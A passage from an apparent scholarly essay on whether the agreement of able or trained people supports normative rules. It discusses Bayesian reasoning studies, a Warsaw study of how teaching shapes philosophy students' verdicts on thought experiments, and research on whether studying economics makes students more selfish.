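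The card task result is awkward for the psychologist Norman Wetherick, a critic of the standard answer. In 1971, Wetherick wrote that the problem would be worth investigating if the people who chose the logically required card were more intelligent, but that there was no evidence they were. Stanovich and West later found some evidence that they were. A test is more persuasive when a rule's opponents have agreed to it in advance than when only its supporters accept it.

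The cab problem showed the opposite pattern. Students who answered above 70%, and so relied on the witness, had higher ability scores than those whose answers were close to the Bayesian 41%. The same happened with a problem about AIDS testing, in which one person in 1,000 has the disease and the test always detects it but also gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people there would be one true positive and about 50 false ones, so a randomly chosen person who tests positive has about a 2% probability of having the disease. Students who answered above 90% had higher ability scores than those who answered below 10%.

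Stanovich and West also gave students arguments for the Bayesian answer to both problems, but the students showed no strong tendency to move towards it on either. Hardman adds that when Stanovich and West presented arguments for and against the standard answer to a base-rate problem, more people switched away from it than towards it.

If the principle is sound, these results count against applying Bayes's rule in the usual way. That is plausible for the cab problem, because its wording leaves out assumptions needed to reach 41%. It is less plausible for the AIDS problem, which states that the person was chosen at random and that nothing else is known about them. Those facts lead to 2%, no matter how many able students disagree. So either the principle fails here or the experiment did not measure understanding properly.

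The psychologist Ulrich Hoffrage found a possible fault in the measurement. Stanovich and West counted any answer between 30% and 70% to the cab problem as Bayesian, and any answer below 10% to the AIDS problem. A student who subtracts the witness's 20% error rate from the 80% success rate gets 60% and counts as Bayesian without having used the rule. A student who answers the AIDS problem with the disease's frequency, 0.1%, also counts as Bayesian. Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer had found in studies that medical students and physicians used this kind of subtraction even more often than Bayesian reasoning when the problem was stated in probabilities. If many of the supposed Bayesians gave an accepted answer without using the rule, their lower ability scores are little evidence about people who understand it.

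Another of Stanovich and West's tasks avoids the problem because it needs no arithmetic. Students imagined they were doctors and chose what they needed to know to judge whether a patient with a rash had an invented disease. Those who chose how often people *without* the disease have the rash scored higher on the SAT, but those who chose how common the disease was did not. Bayes's rule requires both pieces of information, so the correlation supports only one part of the rule.

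The answers of older, abler children are also an uncertain guide to whether a rule is correct. Ralph Hertwig, another critic, pointed to a study in which children read about Mrs Hill, who has grey hair and wrinkles, and judged how likely various descriptions of her were. By a theorem of probability, she cannot be more likely to be a grandmother who works as a waitress than to be a grandmother. Second graders respected this rule 65% of the time and sixth graders only 43%. Hertwig argued that the word "probability" has several ordinary meanings, and that people may sensibly answer a different question from the one the experimenter intended.

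### Ability and schooling

Larrick, Nisbett and Morgan (1993), in *Who Uses the Cost-Benefit Rules of Choice?*, applied the argument from ability to microeconomics. One of the cost-benefit rules tells people to ignore money they have spent and cannot recover. Someone bored at a concert should leave if they have something better to do, whatever the ticket cost. People often break such rules, which raises the question of why anyone should regard them as normative. Larrick and colleagues answered that intelligence is what makes people effective in many environments, so intelligent people should be more likely to use the most effective reasoning. If they are also more likely to use cost-benefit rules, that is a reason to think the rules are good.

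But able people also tend to have had more schooling, including schooling in these rules. If a university taught the opposite rules, ability would probably correlate with accepting those instead, because the best students would learn them fastest.

Teaching changes how people use these rules. In *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life*, the same three researchers studied people with extensive formal training in the rules and also gave brief training to randomly chosen beginners. Training affected reasoning and reported behaviour in both groups. Because the beginners were chosen at random, neither ability nor an earlier liking for economics can explain the difference in their results. The experiment shows that the rules can be taught, and therefore that agreement with them can come from teaching alone.

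A common remedy is to compare people of different ability who have taken the same courses. Stanovich and West's correlations in the table above are simple ones, without any such adjustment. An invented example shows how much it could matter. Suppose the number of statistics courses a student has taken correlates at 0.5 with SAT scores and at 0.5 with scores on the statistical reasoning task. The correlation between SAT and reasoning, holding courses constant, would be

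(0.376 − 0.5 × 0.5) / √[(1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.5²)] = 0.126 / 0.75 ≈ 0.17

instead of the observed 0.38. If both of the other correlations were 0.61, almost nothing would remain. Few students in an introductory psychology class have taken enough statistics for correlations that strong, so schooling of this kind is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But a count of university courses would miss whatever they learned about logic and probability at school.

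Adjusting for courses can also remove too much. If able students see the merits of a rule and then take a course to learn more about it, holding courses constant would discard some of the independent agreement the researcher was looking for.

In an analysis of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, intelligence was the strongest predictor of whether non-economists share economists' beliefs. Education had previously seemed by far the best predictor, but its estimated effect fell sharply once the researchers controlled for intelligence. Education still mattered more for some subjects, especially international economics. This is some evidence that intelligence is not just a proxy for time spent in school. But the survey measures intelligence with a ten-word vocabulary test, and schooling improves vocabulary too. Years of education are also a crude measure of exposure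 to economics, which intelligent people may pick up from newspapers or colleagues without taking a course. Testing intelligence and agreement before any teaching would be more convincing.

### Whose reflection counts

The background to these studies is a disagreement about how human judgement could justify a rule at all. The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed that people justify rules of inference by adjusting rules and particular inferences to fit each other. They give up a rule if it leads to a conclusion they cannot accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. John Rawls later gave the name "reflective equilibrium" to the state in which rules and judgements agree and nothing seems to need further revision. The equilibrium is "narrow" if it balances only rules and judgements about cases, and "wide" if it also includes background theories, such as theories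 of probability or human psychology.

L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that a theory of rationality should organise the intuitive judgements of ordinary people who have had no special instruction. On this view, psychologists cannot discover that most people are irrational, because the theory is built from judgements people already make. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had argued a year earlier that ordinary people can accept a bad rule even after reflection. For example, many people believe that a coin is due to land tails after a run of heads, and may still believe it after careful thought. Stich and Nisbett proposed relying on the reflective equilibrium of experts. Paul Thagard labelled Cohen's approach "populist" and Stich and Nisbett's "elitist".

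Each approach has a drawback for validating a model. Cohen's ordinary reasoners have usually not learned the model, but they may not understand it either. Stich and Nisbett's experts understand it, but most of them learned it from its supporters and passed examinations in it. Allais opposed the model he was testing, but he had the same difficulty. Mongin describes how Allais tried to discover what rational people choose by questioning decision theorists and students at an elite engineering school. Anyone who selects a panel for its rationality needs a way to recognise rationality that does not depend on the panel's answers.

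Stanovich and West pointed out that on almost every disputed task, some untrained people give the experts' answer, and researchers can study how these people differ from the rest. Their agreement gives those who defer to experts some evidence that doesn't come from people trained in the rule. But if the untrained people who agree with the experts turn out to be less thoughtful than those who don't, the comparison would support the experts' critics.

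Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans argue that no data about people can decide between norms, because what people think does not imply anything about what they ought to think. The finding that intelligent people follow a rule is also only a fact about what people think, so Stanovich and West need the additional premise that intelligent people's judgements tend to be right. Their correlations don't establish that premise.

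In the notation used earlier, the missing premise is that a is larger than b. Researchers could check this without first settling the disputed rule. They could take rules that have a proof, or decisions where an outcome criterion shows who did better, and see whether abler or better-informed people judge those correctly. If they do, their opinion on a similar but disputed rule has some weight, as a doctor's opinion does after many correct diagnoses. The AIDS problem is a reason to be cautious about extending that trust, because the abler students favoured the wrong answer. Elqayam and Evans could also reply that no such track record exists for questions like Allais's, where people disagree about what a good choice is. That objection seems right, and on such questions reflective judgements can show what people are prepared to endorse but not whether it is correct.

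Elqayam and Evans also criticize research on reasoning for relying too heavily on untrained participants. Experimenters commonly exclude people who have studied logic, so psychologists know less than they should about how education changes reasoning. This is a serious gap in the study of how people actually reason, but excluding people with training makes sense for a researcher who wants to use people's agreement as evidence for a rule.

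### Explaining, arguing and rewarding

Hardman's subtitle is "I understand it, but don't accept it". One of Hardman's examples comes from an experiment by Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein, in which people tried to draw a red marble without looking. One dish held 1 red marble in 10. The other held between 5 and 9 in 100, which gave worse odds. Many people preferred the larger dish, and often said they knew the smaller one gave better odds but felt luckier with the larger one.

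These people understood the odds. It is less clear whether they rejected the rule, since they seem to have agreed that the small dish was better and then acted on a feeling. The example shows that choices alone are an unreliable measure of acceptance. People can also make choices that fit a rule they don't favour. In a 1979 study by MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson, which Mongin reports, 19 subjects made choices and then rated general rules from 0 to 10. For one type of problem, the 10 subjects whose choices fitted expected utility theory perfectly gave its rules lower average ratings than the Allais-style rule of preferring certainty. Researchers looking only at choices would have counted all ten as supporters of the theory.

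Mongin proposes asking people for choices, then for their opinion of general rules, and then for new choices. For the experiment, he would count as rational anyone whose new choices match the rules they endorsed. A follower of Allais can pass this test as easily as a follower of Savage. V. Eli used a version of this method in a doctoral thesis, and more of the subjects who passed endorsed an Allais-style rule than an expected utility rule.

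How useful the final choices are as evidence depends on what happens between the two rounds. Experimenters can explain a rule, argue for it or reward people for following it, and in practice it is easy to slide from one to another.

- **Explaining** means stating what the rule requires, working through its consequences and leaving open whether to adopt it. Savage's table of tickets does this if the experimenter adds nothing more. It shows which choices the axiom rules out, and a reader can see that and still prefer Gambles 1 and 4.
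- **Arguing** means giving reasons to adopt the rule. Good reasons are part of understanding, but the Osnabrück results show how misleading a case for one side can be. Every subject should read the best case for each serious rival, in random order, and a comparison group should choose again without reading anything.
- **Rewarding** means giving marks, praise or money for the model's answer. People then have a reason to give that answer whether or not they accept it, so their agreement says little. The payments in Osnabrück were different, because subjects received the outcome of whatever gamble they had chosen.

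People's acceptance of a rule is most informative after the rule has been explained to them, and it can still be informative after they have heard balanced arguments about it. The economist Itzhak Gilboa, whose views Dietrich and colleagues discuss, recommends "preaching" classical decision theory and calling it a successful norm if people then want to change their choices. This test is fair only if someone argues equally well for the rival theory, because otherwise a skilful speaker could make almost any theory pass.

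The experimenter must also measure understanding separately from acceptance. If rejecting the independence axiom counts as proof of misunderstanding it, everyone who understands the axiom accepts it by definition. It is better to ask subjects which pairs of gambles the axiom allows, including pairs they would never choose themselves. Someone who answers correctly and still prefers Gambles 1 and 4 understands the axiom well enough for that preference to count as rejecting it.

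## Philosophy students and the answers they were taught

Philosophers often test a theory by imagining a case and asking whether the theory gives the right verdict. The people who judge these cases are mostly other philosophers, who understand the theories well but also learned many of the cases as students, along with the textbook verdicts. In a University of Warsaw study published in 2023, philosophy students answered questions before and after their teachers discussed particular cases. The results can help show how much teaching shapes such verdicts.

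### Imagined cases and the expertise defence

According to a traditional theory, knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier described two cases that seem to refute this. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. In fact Jones is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified but true only by luck, so Gettier judged that Smith does not know it. Philosophers now call such stories Gettier cases.

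In the Fake Barns case, a driver looks at a roadside barn and correctly believes that it is a barn, without realising that the area is full of fakes that look just like real ones. The textbook verdict is that the driver does not know it is a barn, but untrained people tend to disagree. Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues found in *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments* that members of the public attribute knowledge in such cases, though less readily than in ordinary ones.

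Since the early 2000s, experiments have found that people's verdicts on imagined cases can vary with factors irrelevant to the truth, such as the order in which they read the cases. Most of the early subjects were American undergraduates, and many philosophers responded with the "expertise defence", which holds that only trained philosophers' verdicts matter. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, explains the reasoning by comparison with physics, where professionals can largely ignore lay opinion. But Horvath adds that the defence requires philosophers to be good at the specific task of judging imagined cases, as well as knowledgeable about philosophy.

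Timothy Williamson, a prominent supporter of the defence, has observed that fully trained philosophers seem to disagree about such cases much less than novices do. Training would reduce disagreement whether it improved judgement or taught everyone the same answers.

### The Warsaw study

Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel followed 226 undergraduates in philosophy or cognitive science for about three and a half years. The students answered the same questions about ten cases seven times, at the start of each of their six semesters and again at the start of the next academic year. The cognitive science students served as controls, to show how answers change with age and university education in general.

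For most cases, students answered yes or no and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a yes as positive and a no as negative, which produced a score from −5 to +5. A student who was fully confident that the driver knows it is a barn would score +5.

In their first year, the philosophy students took a course in epistemology, the theory of knowledge, which covered Gettier cases and Fake Barns thoroughly in the first semester. By the second measurement, their scores had fallen relative to the controls' by 2.26 points on the Gettier case and 1.86 points on Fake Barns. Both changes were towards the textbook verdict.

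Most students in both groups denied knowledge in the Gettier case from the beginning, so the course strengthened an existing majority. On Fake Barns, the philosophy students' average moved from attributing knowledge to denying it and stayed there for the rest of the study, while the controls kept attributing it. People who had not yet learned the textbook verdicts therefore gave much more support to the one on the Gettier case than to the one on Fake Barns.

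These averages don't show how many students changed their minds. The philosophy students' score on the Gettier case, taken alone, fell by 1.63 points. A fall of about that size could come from one student in five switching from a fairly confident yes (+4) to an equally confident no (−4), or from smaller changes among many more students. Knobe (2026) points out another difficulty with making people choose one answer, which is that they may feel drawn towards both. Some students may have felt the same pull towards each answer before and after the course, but chosen differently.

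The results for all ten cases were mixed:

| Case | Question | When the philosophy programme covered it | Change among philosophy students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gettier | Does someone know what is true only by luck? | First semester | Large, towards the textbook verdict |
| Fake Barns | Does the driver know it is a barn? | First semester | Large, towards the textbook verdict |
| Truetemp | Does a man know the temperature if he is unaware why his beliefs about it are accurate? | Not covered | Small |
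| Violinist | Must you stay connected to a stranger who needs your body to live? | Second year | Away from the textbook verdict, then back |
| Frankfurt | Is a killer responsible if he could not have done otherwise? | Brief mention in the fourth semester | Slightly towards the textbook verdict, at the last measurement |
| Gödel/Schmidt | Whom does a name refer to if its bearer stole the work that made him famous? | Third semester and third year | Towards the textbook verdict, but before the third semester |
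| Twin Earth | Is a liquid water if it has a different chemical make-up? | Mainly third semester and third year | Less confident in the textbook verdict, as were the controls |
| Harmful side effect | Did someone cause a side effect intentionally? | Brief mention in an optional course | One shift away from the orthodox theory |
| Experience Machine | Would you give up real life for a machine that supplies pleasant experiences? | Not covered | None |
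| Teleportation | If a faulty teleporter makes two copies of you, is either one you? | Similar cases in the fourth semester | None |

Some of the smaller changes may be chance. The Frankfurt case came with three questions, which brought the total to 12. With six intervals between measurements, that makes 72 comparisons between the groups, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant even if teaching had no effect. The changes on the Gettier case (p < 0.001) and Fake Barns (p = 0.005) are much harder to dismiss, especially since they came straight after the relevant classes. They also held up in an analysis limited to students who had completed nearly every questionnaire.

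The controls also had 150 compulsory hours of philosophy. They took an introductory course in their second semester and later studied philosophy of language and of mind. Their courses covered Gödel/Schmidt and Twin Earth, so the comparison could easily miss an effect of teaching on those cases. This doesn't undermine the early results on knowledge, because the second measurement came at the start of the second semester, before the controls took the introductory course.

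### The case nobody taught

Truetemp is the new case in the crossed design described earlier. It is also about knowledge, but as far as the researchers know, no undergraduate course at Warsaw covered it. In the story, by the philosopher Keith Lehrer, surgery gives a man accurate beliefs about the current temperature. He doesn't know where these beliefs come from and accepts them without thinking. The usual verdict is that he does not know the temperature. If the epistemology course had taught students a general skill in judging claims to knowledge, their answers to Truetemp should have changed too.

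The researchers concluded that little carried over, but their figures are less clear. The philosophy students' average on Truetemp fell by only about 0.6 points between the first two measurements, while the controls' average rose by 1.67. The two changes differ by 2.25 points, compared with 2.26 for the Gettier case and 1.86 for Fake Barns. Subtracting the controls' change in each case would therefore show no extra effect for the taught cases.

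The Warsaw researchers don't credit the Truetemp result to philosophical training, because most of the change was in the control group. That is reasonable, since there is no obvious reason why a semester of cognitive science would make people more willing to attribute knowledge to the man in the case. The controls' first answers may just have been unusually low. But if the philosophy students' answers would otherwise have risen as the controls' did, the course influenced their answers to a case they had never discussed. With only one untaught case about knowledge, the study can't rule out that influence.

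Truetemp is also a flawed test of whether a skill carries over, because it raises a different question from the taught cases. In a Gettier case, the belief is true by luck. Truetemp's beliefs about the temperature are reliably accurate, and the doubt is whether that is enough for knowledge when he has no idea why they are accurate. A student could have learned that luck rules out knowledge and still have no reason to change an answer about Truetemp. A fairer test would be an unfamiliar story about luck, such as one in which somebody happens to read the correct time from a stopped clock.

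The other drawback is that philosophers may not agree about Truetemp. If they don't, training can hardly bring students closer to a consensus. Schroer and Schroer, in *Two potential problems with philosophical intuitions*, doubt that there is one. Some philosophers think that animals can have knowledge without being able to give reasons for their beliefs, and they may say the same of Truetemp while denying that he has a more demanding, human kind of knowledge.

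### A skill or a set of beliefs

The Warsaw researchers considered three accounts of what philosophical training might teach:

- a general method for judging imagined cases, which should change verdicts in every area of philosophy;
- a skill belonging to one branch, such as epistemology or ethics, which should change verdicts throughout that branch;
- a narrower skill that applies to one concept or part of a concept, which should change only a few verdicts at a time.

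The researchers did not find a change that covered all areas, and whole branches did not change together either. Answers to the Violinist and Frankfurt cases shifted at some point, but answers to the Experience Machine, another case from ethics, did not. This left the narrowest account, in which the skill is specific to single cases, though the ability to give the right verdict on one case can hardly be called a skill. The researchers found this account unsatisfying because almost any pattern of results would fit it.

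They prefer a simpler explanation, that students adopted beliefs about particular cases. Courses often require students to know the standard verdict, and some students may accept it without much thought. On this view, philosophers differ from other people mainly in having accepted the standard verdicts, and the agreement Williamson noticed among them consists largely of taught answers.

The timing of the changes on the Gettier case and Fake Barns supports this explanation but doesn't exclude the rival one. In an informal survey after the study, the epistemology lecturers all said they had worked hard to make students understand these two cases. Lecturers in most of the other courses had not expected such thorough understanding. So the largest changes followed the most careful explanations. Stanovich and West's understanding/acceptance principle would also predict this pattern if the textbook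 verdicts were correct. The study didn't measure understanding separately, so it cannot distinguish students who saw the point from students who remembered the answer.

Horvath reports an experiment by Wysocki (2017) that gives some support to the Warsaw explanation. Participants read a stopped-clock case with an argument for or against attributing knowledge, and neither argument significantly affected their verdicts. If a brief argument doesn't change people's minds, something else in the epistemology course may have, such as the teacher's authority or the prospect of an exam. Or perhaps students need weeks of discussion to appreciate an argument they would ignore on a questionnaire.

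The Violinist case fits neither explanation well. The textbook verdict, from an article by Judith Jarvis Thomson, is that you have no duty to stay connected to the violinist. After the first semester of the ethics course, philosophy students' scores moved about one point towards such a duty, and a semester later they moved back. Students repeating a taught answer would have moved the other way. If the shift was real, classroom discussion can move people away from the textbook verdict, at least for a time. The researchers suspect that ethics teachers more often encourage students to challenge the consensus, while epistemology teachers explain why it is right.

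The Gödel/Schmidt result also fits poorly, because philosophy students moved towards the textbook verdict before they reached the class that covered the case. The researchers suggest that a logic course may have mentioned the case earlier, but they couldn't check, because until the fourth semester they didn't ask students which cases they had discussed.

The study also tested for selection effects. At the first measurement, philosophy students were already less willing than the controls to attribute knowledge in Fake Barns, so part of the later gap existed before the course. There was no sign that dissenters left in greater numbers, since students who had dropped out of the study by the third measurement had given much the same first answers as those who remained. But a sample this size could easily miss a modest difference, and the check doesn't cover who goes on to a doctorate or an academic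 job.

### Replies on behalf of training

Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, argue that nobody should expect philosophers to be good or bad at judging cases in general. People seem to judge what others know with the same mental processes they use to predict other people's behaviour, while their verdicts on sacrificing one person to save several appear to depend more on emotion. Each process is open to its own errors, so training might correct errors in one but not in the other. If Egler and Ross are right, a narrow skill is what a successful course would produce, and the Warsaw researchers were too quick to find it unsatisfying. Giving students several new stories that depend on the same point as the taught one would help tell a narrow skill from a remembered answer.

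Skill may also take longer to develop than a first degree allows. Some readers of Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?*, which reported the study, objected that undergraduates are not professional philosophers. Maćkiewicz replied that several supporters of the expertise defence, including Williamson, believe at least some of the skill develops during undergraduate study, but accepted that any generalisation to professionals should be limited.

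Students' agreement with an answer they were taught is not further evidence for it, just as the graduates' agreement added nothing to the proof of Bayes's rule. The answer may still be correct. In *Forming Impressions*, a series on The Brains Blog, a philosopher describes much of philosophy as people talking one another into what they consider better intuitions, and a teacher who points out that Smith was merely lucky may be doing that.

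Schroer and Schroer make a similar distinction. They call an intuition "theory-laden" if a theory the person already holds has influenced it. An astronomer who believes that the Earth moves may see a sunrise differently from one who believes that the Sun does, and the first astronomer's view is more accurate because the theory behind it is true. A theory-laden intuition can likewise be accurate, but it is not neutral evidence for the theory that shaped it. Schroer and Schroer think disagreement among well-informed philosophers is a sign of such influence, since people who understand a question should otherwise tend to give the same answer. That is plausible but not conclusive, because a hard question can also divide people who have no theory about it.

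For Fake Barns, the taught answer may not even be correct. In a survey that Horvath ran with Alex Wiegmann, specialists in epistemology on average attributed knowledge in a story of this type, contrary to the textbook verdict, and their opinions were fairly polarised. In a later study, philosophers leaned against attributing knowledge, while laypeople leaned towards it. The Warsaw students may have learned the textbook verdict as settled when specialists are divided on it.

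### Professional philosophers

Studies of professionals mostly test whether training protects people from irrelevant influences. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave ethics specialists and laypeople moral cases in different orders. The order changed the specialists' verdicts as much as the laypeople's. In a second study, this was still true when specialists had to reflect before answering, when they already knew the cases, and when they reported having a settled opinion.

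Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five effects of wording and presentation. Across the five scenarios combined, these effects influenced both moral philosophers and laypeople. The influence was somewhat smaller for the philosophers, but not statistically significantly so. The largest effect came from describing the same outcomes as either lives saved or lives lost.

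In another scenario, a man could save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise, but the shark would then kill a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more readily that he should make the noise when the question mentioned the swimmers being saved than when it mentioned the fisherman being killed. Philosophers' answers did not differ significantly between the two wordings. In an online discussion, the researchers conceded that the result for this scenario would not remain significant after a correction for testing several effects at once.

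Other findings against philosophers have turned out to be weak. One study reported that philosophers judge an act differently when they, rather than someone else, do it in the story. Horvath and Wiegmann found no such effect in either group. Another study reported that the smell of disinfectant influenced philosophers' moral judgements, but experiments of that type have generally not held up.

Someone repeating a memorised verdict should give the same answer whatever story came before. If the order of the stories changes a philosopher's answer, the philosopher is probably judging the case to some extent, so *t*, the probability of repeating a taught answer, is below one. But in these experiments philosophers' judgements were no steadier than laypeople's, so the order effects give no reason to prefer philosophers' independent judgement.

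In *Intuition Fail*, Buckwalter (2016) warns against concluding that philosophers have no expertise, because experts in other fields also make such mistakes. Horvath cites a chess study in which the order of problems affected masters but not grandmasters. But philosophers, unlike chess players, usually don't find out quickly when they have misjudged something.

There is better evidence that philosophers understand the cases. In Horvath and Wiegmann's survey about knowledge, 3.8% of the specialists agreed that a girl knew the outcome of a coin flip, compared with 33.8% of laypeople. Philosophers also answered more consistently than laypeople across different versions of the Experience Machine, although 29% of them were inconsistent.

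Samuel Schindler and Pierre Saint-Germier compared philosophers with non-philosophers in a study of 484 people. The philosophers were slightly better at recognising which details of a story were relevant to the verdict, and their verdicts differed significantly from the non-philosophers' on three of six cases. Schindler and Saint-Germier use these results to support a more modest expertise defence. They argue that philosophers' verdicts can be preferable because philosophers are better informed, even if they are just as open to bias as everyone else.

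Schroer and Schroer describe philosophy students who confuse determinism, the idea that earlier events fix everything that happens, with fatalism. When a survey asks these students whether anyone would be morally responsible if determinism were true, their answers may be about fatalism instead. A course that clears up this confusion makes their later answers more useful, but it may also introduce the teacher's favourite theory of responsibility.

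### Different training and different verdicts on names

Verdicts about Saul Kripke's Gödel/Schmidt case, which concerns proper names, allow a comparison between fields. In the case, the only thing most people have heard about Kurt Gödel is that he proved a famous theorem about arithmetic. Unknown to them, a man called Schmidt proved it and Gödel stole it. On Kripke's theory, the name "Gödel" still refers to the thief, because a chain of use connects the name to him. On the rival "descriptivist" theory, a name refers to whoever fits the description that speakers associate with it, so "Gödel" would refer to Schmidt.

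The philosopher Edouard Machery tested a version of this case on laypeople and several kinds of language specialist. According to Horvath, 83.9% of philosophers of language and 76.9% of laypeople gave Kripke's answer, a difference that was not significant, but the specialists differed significantly from one another. The Warsaw researchers report that, in the same study, philosophers of language and semanticists, who study meaning, leaned more towards Kripke than comparably educated laypeople. Linguists who work on discourse, the history of languages, or language in society and culture leaned more towards descriptions. The two accounts differ on how far philosophers diverge from laypeople, perhaps because the second counts semanticists with the philosophers, but both report that the specialists were divided.

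This division is a problem for anyone who wants to defer to the experts, because the choice of department would influence the verdict. Machery questioned each person only once, so the cause could be either instruction or selection. A newer study may provide more evidence of how wide such gaps are. Bauer (2026) announced in *Survey* in July that Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe were recruiting philosophers to judge several imagined cases, so that their answers could be compared with those of non-philosophers.

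A researcher can use the division to decide whose agreement to count most, even without knowing its cause. A philosopher of language who says that "Gödel" refers to the thief may be repeating what Kripke wrote. The same answer from a sociolinguist counts fully as evidence if their training favoured descriptions, as does agreement from any rater who learned a rival model.

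## How learning or using an economic theory changes behaviour

Economists often assume that people act to increase their own gains, and most undergraduate textbooks build their models on that assumption. Several experiments have found that economics students behave more selfishly than other students. A supporter of the self-interest model could cite these results as confirmation, but the students may have learned to behave as the model predicts, or selfish people may be more likely to choose economics. If the students did learn to be more selfish, the theory changed how they treat other people, whereas the Warsaw philosophy students only gave verdicts on stories. That change makes the theory look more accurate than it was.

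### Free riding

Marwell and Ames (1981), in *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?*, reported experiments with a public goods game, in which people choose between keeping money and putting it into a pool that benefits everyone. In the basic version, 32 high school students each received 225 tokens and were told they belonged to a group of 80. A token earned one cent if kept. If put into the pool, it earned about 2.2 cents, split equally among all 80 members, so the contributor got back only about 0.03 cents.

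| The student | The other 79 | The student's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | Keep everything | $2.25 |
| Contributes everything | Contribute everything | $4.95 |
| Keeps everything | Contribute everything | $6.65 |
| Contributes everything | Keep everything | $0 |

(The pool paid out in steps, so the last two figures differ slightly from exact shares.)

A purely self-interested student would "free ride", keeping every token and hoping others contribute. If everyone does this, each student earns $2.25 instead of a possible $4.95. Marwell and Ames asked prominent experts what theory predicted, and five of the six who answered said people would contribute nothing or almost nothing. The students instead contributed 42% of their tokens, and in most later versions the average was between 40% and 60%.

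The exception was a group of 32 first-semester graduate students in economics, who contributed 20%. They came closer than anyone else to behaving as the strict model predicts, though they still did not match it. More than a third refused to say what a fair contribution would be or gave answers too complicated to classify. Marwell and Ames suggested that economics might attract people preoccupied with the rational allocation of money, or that economists might start to behave as their theories predict. Only two of the 32 could name the theory behind the experiment, which is a reason to doubt that the students were deliberately applying it.

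The groups were also poorly matched. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) points out that the other subjects were high school students and undergraduates, about half of them female, while graduate students in economics are mostly male. In the paper's own experiment, men cooperated less than women.

That experiment used a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting therefore pays a dollar more whatever the other player does.

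Economics majors defected in 60.4% of their choices and other students in 38.8%. After controlling for sex, year of study and the version of the game, the gap was about 17 percentage points. When players could first promise each other to cooperate, the gap almost disappeared (28.6% against 25.9%), even though nobody could enforce the promises.

Frank and colleagues also compared students at different stages, using the versions without promises. Among economics majors, the defection rate was 73.7% in the first two years and 70.0% in the last two. Among students in other majors, it was 53.7% and 40.2%. Economics courses may have prevented students from becoming more cooperative as they grew older. But the gap between the majors was already 20 points in the first two years, compared with 30 in the last two, and the students at each stage were different people.

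Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) surveyed the same students at the start and end of a semester. One question described a business owner who receives ten computers but is billed for only nine. Students estimated how likely the owner was to report the mistake, and how likely they would be to report it themselves. Answers moved furthest towards dishonesty in a microeconomics course whose lecturer emphasised the prisoner's dilemma. They moved less in one whose lecturer specialised in the economy of Maoist China, and least in an astronomy course. We would expect this order if the teaching caused the change, although students were only predicting their own honesty and had no money at stake.

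### Who chooses economics

At the University of Zurich, students used to decide every semester whether to give 7 francs to a fund for needy students and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. Frey and Meier, in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, analysed 96,783 such decisions by 28,586 students. Economics and business students gave to at least one fund 61.8% of the time, compared with 68.7% for other students. The gap already existed when students made their first decision, before their first lecture, at 68.0% compared with 72.8%.

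Most of this selection effect came from business students. All students in the faculty took the same courses for about two years before choosing between business and economics. During those years, students who later chose economics gave 73% of the time, more than the average student, and those who later chose business gave 61%. If economic theory made people selfish, one would expect the economics students to be less generous, because they study it more intensively.

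Frey and Meier tested for an effect of instruction by comparing each student's decisions with the same student's earlier ones, which removes any fixed difference between people. They found no significant effect of an additional semester of economics, but the estimate is not very precise. If the effect built up steadily over eight semesters, the 95% margin of error implied by their figures would allow the odds of giving to fall by almost half or rise by about a third. The Zurich records are therefore good evidence of selection and weaker evidence that teaching has no effect.

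*Does Economics Make you Selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2019) lists several ways an economics course might change students. They might copy the selfish person in the models, find excuses for selfishness, or adjust their values to avoid a conflict with what they are studying. The researchers tested 207 students from four intermediate microeconomics courses and a nutrition course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The students played games for real money and answered questions about politics at the start and end of the semester.

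*Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (Girardi, 2024) reports that the economics students began the semester slightly less generous and much more favourable to markets than the comparison students. A difference-in-differences comparison showed little further change in generosity or views on markets. The only other possible effect was that economics students became less opposed to a very restrictive statement about immigration, which has no obvious connection with the self-interest model. Students in an intermediate course have usually taken an introductory one, so some of them may have changed before the study began.

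Research in China avoids that problem. *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?* (Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler, 2025) reports that Chen, Lin and Wang used cut-offs in university admissions to compare economics students with others, and found no difference in games of trust and sharing. Applicants just above and just below a cut-off are likely to be very similar, so any later difference between them would probably come from the degree.

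Petersen and colleagues found evidence of both selection and instruction effects. Their 2010 data cover 218 business and social work students in Berlin, some in their first week and others near the end of their degree. In six games, the students divided money between themselves and a stranger. After adjustment for age and sex, first-term business students left the stranger an average of about 7 percentage points less than first-term social work students did. For final-term business students, the gap was about 14 points. If these figures are taken at face value, selection explains half of the final gap and instruction explains the other half.

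But the first-term and final-term students were different people, so the more generous business students may have dropped out. The study questioned each person only once, so it could not check for this in the way the Warsaw researchers did with their philosophy students. Petersen and colleagues point out that the two groups of business students did not differ significantly in their broader values, as they might have if generous students had left. This is some evidence against the dropout explanation, but people who give similar answers on a values questionnaire can still differ in how they share ten euros.

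### Twenty dollars and a short lesson

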